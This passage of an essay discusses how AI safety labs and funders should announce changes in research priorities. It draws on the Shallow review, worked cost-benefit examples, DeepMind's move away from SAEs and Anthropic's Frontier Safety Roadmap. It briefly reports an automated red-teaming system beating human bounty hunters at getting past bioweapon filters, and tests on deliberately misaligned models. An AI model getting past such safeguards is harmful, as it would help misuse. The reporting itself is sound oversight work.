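Public reviews of the whole field make up for some of this. The best known is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, which reached its third edition in 2025. Arb Research went through every preprint on alignment, all the posts on the field's main technical forum and a year of Twitter, and arranged about 800 links by research agenda. Each entry lists the main people, funders, criticisms and recent results. The review is meant to help new researchers find their way around and learn whom to ask for "actual information". It also records what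 did not work out, which few research groups do for themselves.

For a newcomer in a city without an AI safety office, this is probably the closest substitute for a month at Constellation. It covers many more agendas than any one person's friends do, and it includes criticism that a team might leave off its own website. A reader who compares two editions can notice that an agenda has stopped producing results, even if nobody has announced its end.

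But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. That excluded private documents and chat servers, where most news of an unannounced change would appear. They also acknowledge that they mostly capture the kind of work that people can already write papers about. Their entry on Anthropic lists the leaders of its safety teams, but has a question mark where the name of the Safeguards team's leader should be. If the reviewers could not establish from public sources who ran one of the world's best-known safety teams, they had little chance of noticing that three people had moved out of it.

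A yearly review may also take until December to report that a laboratory changed direction in January, and papers from the old agenda can keep coming out for months, making that work look active. Reviewers can cover a change much more easily if it is announced. The 2025 edition lists Google DeepMind's March 2025 post by title among the company's results for the year.

### When speed is worth the price

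An organisation may still be right to change quickly despite these harms. If the old work has become worthless, each month of notice keeps skilled people doing something useless, and newcomers may still join them. If a new danger is urgent, waiting can do more harm than any disruption. The Covid-19 pandemic is an example. Scientists who moved to studying the disease from distant fields did worse than those who came from nearby ones, but papers on it were cited so heavily that many of the newcomers still did better than they would have in their old fields. Citations are a crude measure of usefulness, and in this case they probably understate it.

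In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a laboratory wants to move ten people from one agenda to something more important. Other researchers rely on its software and advice. Each of them will lose two months of work if the laboratory leaves at once, but only half a month if it gives three months' notice and keeps its ten people in place for those three months.

- If the old work is now worthless, waiting costs the laboratory 30 months of useful work. It saves each outsider a month and a half, so it is worthwhile only if more than 20 outsiders depend on the team.
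- If the old work is still half as valuable as the new, waiting costs the equivalent of 15 months, and 10 outsiders are enough to justify it.
- If the old work is worthless and a month of the new work is worth two of the outsiders' months, the number rises to 40.

Few agendas in AI safety have 40 people who depend on one team's software, so a laboratory with urgent work will often be right to move at once. Urgency is a much weaker reason for leaving the change unannounced. A laboratory that moves ten people today can still write a paragraph about it tomorrow, although a company whose lawyers and publicity staff review every post may take longer. Nor does the argument apply to every organisation that feels hurried. In June 2024, Good Ventures' leaders were overstretched, but this problem had built up over years and was not an emergency.

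Moskovitz's account of those years suggests that delaying a change can make it more sudden. He had doubts about some areas for a long time but put off acting "until it became too much". By then there were too many grants to judge one at a time. He had first tried to take "a scalpel to the problem", and when that failed he cut whole areas. If he had acted sooner, he would have disappointed some grantees earlier, but he would probably have disappointed fewer at once and given each of them more time to look elsewhere.

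## How should a change be announced?

Nobody seems to have compared ways of announcing a change of research priorities. The advice to give notice has the best support, because Tham and colleagues measured what happened to research staff when their grants lapsed unexpectedly. Advice about what to put in an announcement rests on argument and a few documented misunderstandings.

### Early notice and false alarms

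Early notice is more useful to outsiders, but it is more often wrong. For example, a team that is thinking of leaving a research agenda could announce now that it will leave, or wait three months until it is sure.

- If the team does leave, each month of waiting wastes 2 researcher-months of work by outsiders who would have chosen other projects had they known.
- If the team announces now and then stays, the false alarm wastes 10 researcher-months, because people abandon projects they should have continued.

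Call the chance of leaving *p*. Waiting wastes 6*p* researcher-months on average, and announcing now wastes 10(1 − *p*). Announcing now is better if 6*p* is larger than 10(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 10 ÷ (10 + 6) = 62.5%

All these figures are invented, and the answer depends on each of them:

| Change to the example | Announce now if the chance of leaving is above |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| The team will be sure in one month | 83.3% |
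| The team will be sure only in six months | 45.5% |
| Waiting wastes 1 researcher-month per month | 76.9% |
| Waiting wastes 4 researcher-months per month | 45.5% |
| A false alarm wastes 5 researcher-months | 45.5% |
| A false alarm wastes 20 researcher-months | 76.9% |

A team that will decide within a month should usually wait until then to announce. It should announce sooner if doctoral students are about to choose their topics, because more people will commit themselves while it waits. A large following is not in itself a reason to announce early, because doubling the number of people who depend on the team doubles both kinds of waste and leaves the threshold at 62.5%.

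The team could also announce that it may leave, and say how likely this is and when it will decide. Suppose this halves the waste caused by waiting, to 3 researcher-months if the team leaves. Suppose also that a false alarm now wastes only 3, because most of those who react can easily change their plans. A tentative notice then wastes 3 whether the team leaves or stays, which makes it the best choice if the chance of leaving is between 50% and 70%. If a random half of the outsiders reacted instead, the notice would waste 3 if the team left and 5 if it stayed. Both figures are halfway between those for the other two options, so the notice could never beat both. A tentative notice is therefore most useful if it is detailed enough for each reader to judge whether to act on it.

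The calculation leaves out the team's own interests. Most of the waste from a late announcement falls on outsiders, but a false alarm embarrasses the team itself, so teams will probably wait longer than they should. Both interpretability teams explained their larger changes up to a year after the changes began.

Publishing plans on a regular date removes some of this temptation, because the team no longer has to decide when its doubts are strong enough to mention. DiGiovanni leads a research agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk on ways for AI systems to bargain that leave no party worse off. In November, he published his plans for the following year in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026). If he did this every November, readers would soon notice when a project disappeared from the list.

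### What to include

An announcement should give the full reason for the change and keep it separate from any experiment published alongside it. Smith and colleagues partly did this in March 2025, when their summary listed the result and the decision as separate points and attributed the decision to "this and parallel work". Readers still argued mostly about the experiment. Publishing the two together was not necessarily a mistake. In the discussion that Marks joined, the person who selected the post for LessWrong's curated list praised it for combining negative results with a deeper change of mind. But the researchers could have listed their other evidence beside the experiment and estimated how much each item influenced them.

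Readers also need to know which assumptions the reasons depend on. In its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team named two: that its main priority was for AGI to go well, and that it wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It warned that people who were confident AGI was far off would not share some of its urgency. It also published its views on which subjects to study in a separate post, so that readers could accept its methods even if they rejected its choice of subjects.

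Stating how confident a team is in its change keeps readers from mistaking a hunch for a firm conclusion, and it can change what they should do. In the earlier example with ten teams and two agendas, keeping five teams on the old agenda was better than keeping one there if the old agenda was at least 36% likely to be as good as the new one. Other teams would therefore have a reason to stay if a departing team put that chance at 40%, but a reason to leave if it put the chance at 10%.

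If a team doesn't explain what it will continue, readers may conclude that it has given up on a method altogether. Google DeepMind explained that it would keep using SAEs for exploration, but confusion remained after its posts. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues still felt the need to distinguish two uses of SAEs that people were confusing. They accepted that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, the use that had produced the negative results, but argued that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for.

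The announcement should also describe what would reverse the decision, so that readers can tell whether later evidence should matter. Google DeepMind's team listed superposition as the first reason complete reverse-engineering still seemed out of reach. Superposition is the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had seemed interpretable. He found that 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change to its size or training data.

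If Cammarata is right, one of the obstacles facing Google DeepMind's team is smaller than the team thought. But testingthewaters cautioned that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether such methods work on models whose designs are secret. Even if they do, it is unclear whether the team should return to its earlier priority. The team had written that it would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, so readable neurons alone would presumably not be enough. It did not specify a task or a score, however. A clearer condition might be using such a method to find a hidden goal in a current model after simpler tools have missed it.

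A team that leaves a research area should say who can take over its tools and data, or people may assume that somebody is still maintaining them. Smith and colleagues' post included an unfinished method of training SAEs that discourages components from being active too often. When a reader questioned whether the method had any principled basis, a member of the team agreed that it might be doing something undesirable. The team would probably have checked the method further if it had continued with SAEs, but "thought it better to release it than not". Others could then use the idea knowing how little the team had tested it.

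Finally, the team should say whether it is advising others to follow. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers who had found SAEs disappointing still considered it reasonable for people with a promising direction to pursue a more ambitious version, but asked readers not to take this to mean that existing SAEs were great. This is more useful to a student than only hearing that some experts have stopped.

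An announcement with all these elements can be short. The laboratory imagined at the start, which moved nine of its twelve researchers from training models to report their mistakes to monitoring AI agents, might write:

> We have moved nine people to monitoring, mainly because it has become more urgent. Our failed experiment in May was about a third of the reason. We are 70% confident in this decision. Three people will continue the old work until at least next June. We would move others back if a model reported 80% of its mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. Our dataset is public, and a university group will maintain it. We are not advising other teams to leave.

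### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

An organisation that changes its plans often may find it easier to keep a public record than to write a new explanation each time. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, most with target dates, for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic logs each change with its reasons, and made twelve entries between 2 April and 19 October 2026. It keeps the full wording of former goals on a separate page. It redacts some details from the public version, but all full-time staff, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company get the complete text.

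Anthropic hopes that the public goals in its Roadmap will push its departments to coordinate, and that other developers will publish their own. Most of the goals are specific projects, so the Roadmap does not cover every change in the company's research. None of the twelve entries mentions the interpretability team's move away from complete reverse-engineering.

A goal dated 19 February 2026 in Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows how the record can work. Anthropic tests its safeguards partly through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways round them. The company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good as all the bounty's participants together at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and described the report it would write to judge the result.

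On 6 October, Anthropic finished comparing an automated system with the bounty's participants on eight questions and three generations of filters, and it logged the result on 19 October. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic also promised a fuller account, which had appeared by 13 November, according to a Chinese technology report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

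Because Anthropic had published its test eight months earlier, outsiders can compare the result with the original aim. The two match closely, but Anthropic assessed its own work, and the reported comparison used only the filters for biological weapons, although the goal also covered chemical weapons.

### Goals that Anthropic weakened or dropped

A success is easy to record. A harder case is the goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which concerned the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The target date was 1 October 2026. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal and explained what had become of each part:

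- It had kept the public constitution up to date and measured its models against it.
- It had used interpretability in its alignment assessments.
- It had tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended.
- It had started checking samples of its training data against the constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

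A company could easily have left out the last two items. The reason for stopping the data checks is also specific enough to dispute. But Anthropic gave no reason for doing less testing on misaligned models. It had promised to "strive to avoid" weakening goals merely because it could not carry them out, and readers cannot tell whether that happened here.

Anthropic had also been more confident about the parts of this goal that did not involve interpretability. But interpretability became a regular part of its assessments, while the tests on misaligned models fell short. Anthropic had hoped interpretability would reveal things that studying behaviour alone could not, but the log does not record whether it did.

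Retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no dated goal under alignment. Anthropic wrote that it was still considering which goals would work best and would publish more later. The same page was not entirely consistent, because it still listed measures for upholding the constitution among the things Anthropic expected to have in place by early 2027.

An earlier change to the same goal was less obvious. Anthropic first said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. Suppose the company rewrites its constitution on 1 March and deploys a model trained on it on 1 July. The public would see the new text by 30 May under the first wording and by 29 September under the second. Anthropic may have meant the second all along, but the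 archive preserves both wordings, so readers can judge for themselves.

Two other changes came with better notice. On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved the resources to a broader security goal and had come to doubt whether isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years. The page published that day gave the new deadline as 15 September in one place, a mistake Anthropic later corrected and logged. Anthropic had also promised to decide by 11 May whether to set a new goal on how long it keeps customers' data. It announced on 5 May that it would not set one, because other internal processes were already driving the work.

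Anthropic counts four of the five goals in the archive as met. That could mean it carries out its plans well, chooses easy goals or marks itself generously. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to version 3 of the company's safety policy was rather negative, describe the Roadmap's goals as non-binding. Mowshowitz expected the Roadmap to influence Anthropic somewhat, but saw nothing in it likely to bind the company in an important way. He concluded that the whole arrangement depends on trust, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

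The archive makes it somewhat easier to check whether that trust is deserved. By November, the Roadmap page mentioned the original 90-day wording only in its log. The page no longer included the full text of the retired goal, with Anthropic's confidence in each part, but the archive did. Anthropic also links to marked-up comparisons for several revisions of its safety policy, though it lists none for version 3.0, the largest change.

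### Telling people privately first

Staff, grantees and close collaborators should probably hear of a change before the public does. They may need to act within days, and they will have questions that the organization cannot answer in a public post. In 2024, Good Ventures told the grantees who were immediately affected before it told the public. A funder can also tell grantees privately about practical help such as exit grants.

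Other documented examples of consultation are small. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he spoke only for himself. Google DeepMind's team asked Jack Lindsey to contrast his approach with its own, and included the differences in its December 2025 post. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end of a project, but was wary of relying on them during it. Such consultation can correct errors and bring out disagreement, but it also lets an organisation ask for softer wording.

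A long private period lets people with the right friends hear first, which is the inequality an announcement is supposed to reduce. It is also hard to keep the news private for long. If 30 people know and each has a 1% chance per day of telling an outsider, the news has a 55% chance of staying private for two days and a 12% chance of staying private for a week. An organisation should therefore choose the public date before it tells anyone, and keep the gap to a few days unless someone needs longer to make urgent arrangements. No study seems to have tested this advice.

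### Stopping rules

A team can make a change less surprising by deciding in advance what would lead it to stop a project. Google DeepMind's team does this for exploratory projects. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. At the end of that period, researchers ideally talk to somebody outside the project. If they haven't found a practical task but want to continue, the team recommends at most one extension, also of fixed length.

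The evidence for this rule is the team's own experience, and it gave a counterexample. Researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two trying to find out what a model's "Assistant" character consists of, without a clear goal. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it, which led to practical tests, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. The team admitted that the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for practical tasks from the start. It thought Lindsey's group could relax the rule because it had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most readers lack.

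Such a limit makes sense when researchers can start on another idea quickly. Suppose half of all new ideas are good, and a good idea has a 20% chance each week of producing a first encouraging result. An idea without one is still 39% likely to be good after two weeks, but only 14% likely after eight. If another idea is ready to try, with a 50% chance of being good, it is sensible to drop the first after two weeks. If starting again takes months, as it often does when researchers change agendas, they should persist for much longer.

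A stopping rule for a whole agenda might therefore specify a test and a date a year or two away. If Google DeepMind's team had published the test of SAEs that Nanda mentioned privately in 2024 and set a deadline for it, students elsewhere would have known which result to wait for.

### Objections

Publishing the reasons for a decision can make it harder to reverse, because people may be reluctant to abandon a position they have defended in public. A log of missed targets can also tempt an organisation to set vague goals, or none. Anthropic's log shows that the company postponed and retired some goals, so publishing them had not prevented it from changing course. But the company's only explanation for setting no new goal on data retention was that a deadline would not help, and an organisation could say that about almost anything it preferred not to promise. If a team states how confident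 it is in a decision and what would lead it to reverse it, changing course should be less embarrassing, though this is an argument rather than a finding.

Explanations can also become public relations. Anthropic wrote that customers and policymakers should know where safety practices are heading, so its Roadmap is partly addressed to people it wants to impress. Mowshowitz complained that under the new policy Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. An explanation is harder for less reliable organisations to imitate if it includes details that make its writer look worse, or the result of a test published in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on outside review of the company's Risk Reports. A reviewer could check the Roadmap in the same way.

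Announcements also take time that researchers could spend on research. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post had eight authors and has an estimated reading time of 32 minutes on LessWrong. Nanda put it and its companion online at 4 a.m. the day before he presented them, and used an image generator to make most of his slides. But few changes need so much explanation. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team included a note on its priorities in a collection of short updates. The team asked readers to treat the collection's results like remarks a colleague might make for a few minutes at a lab meeting.
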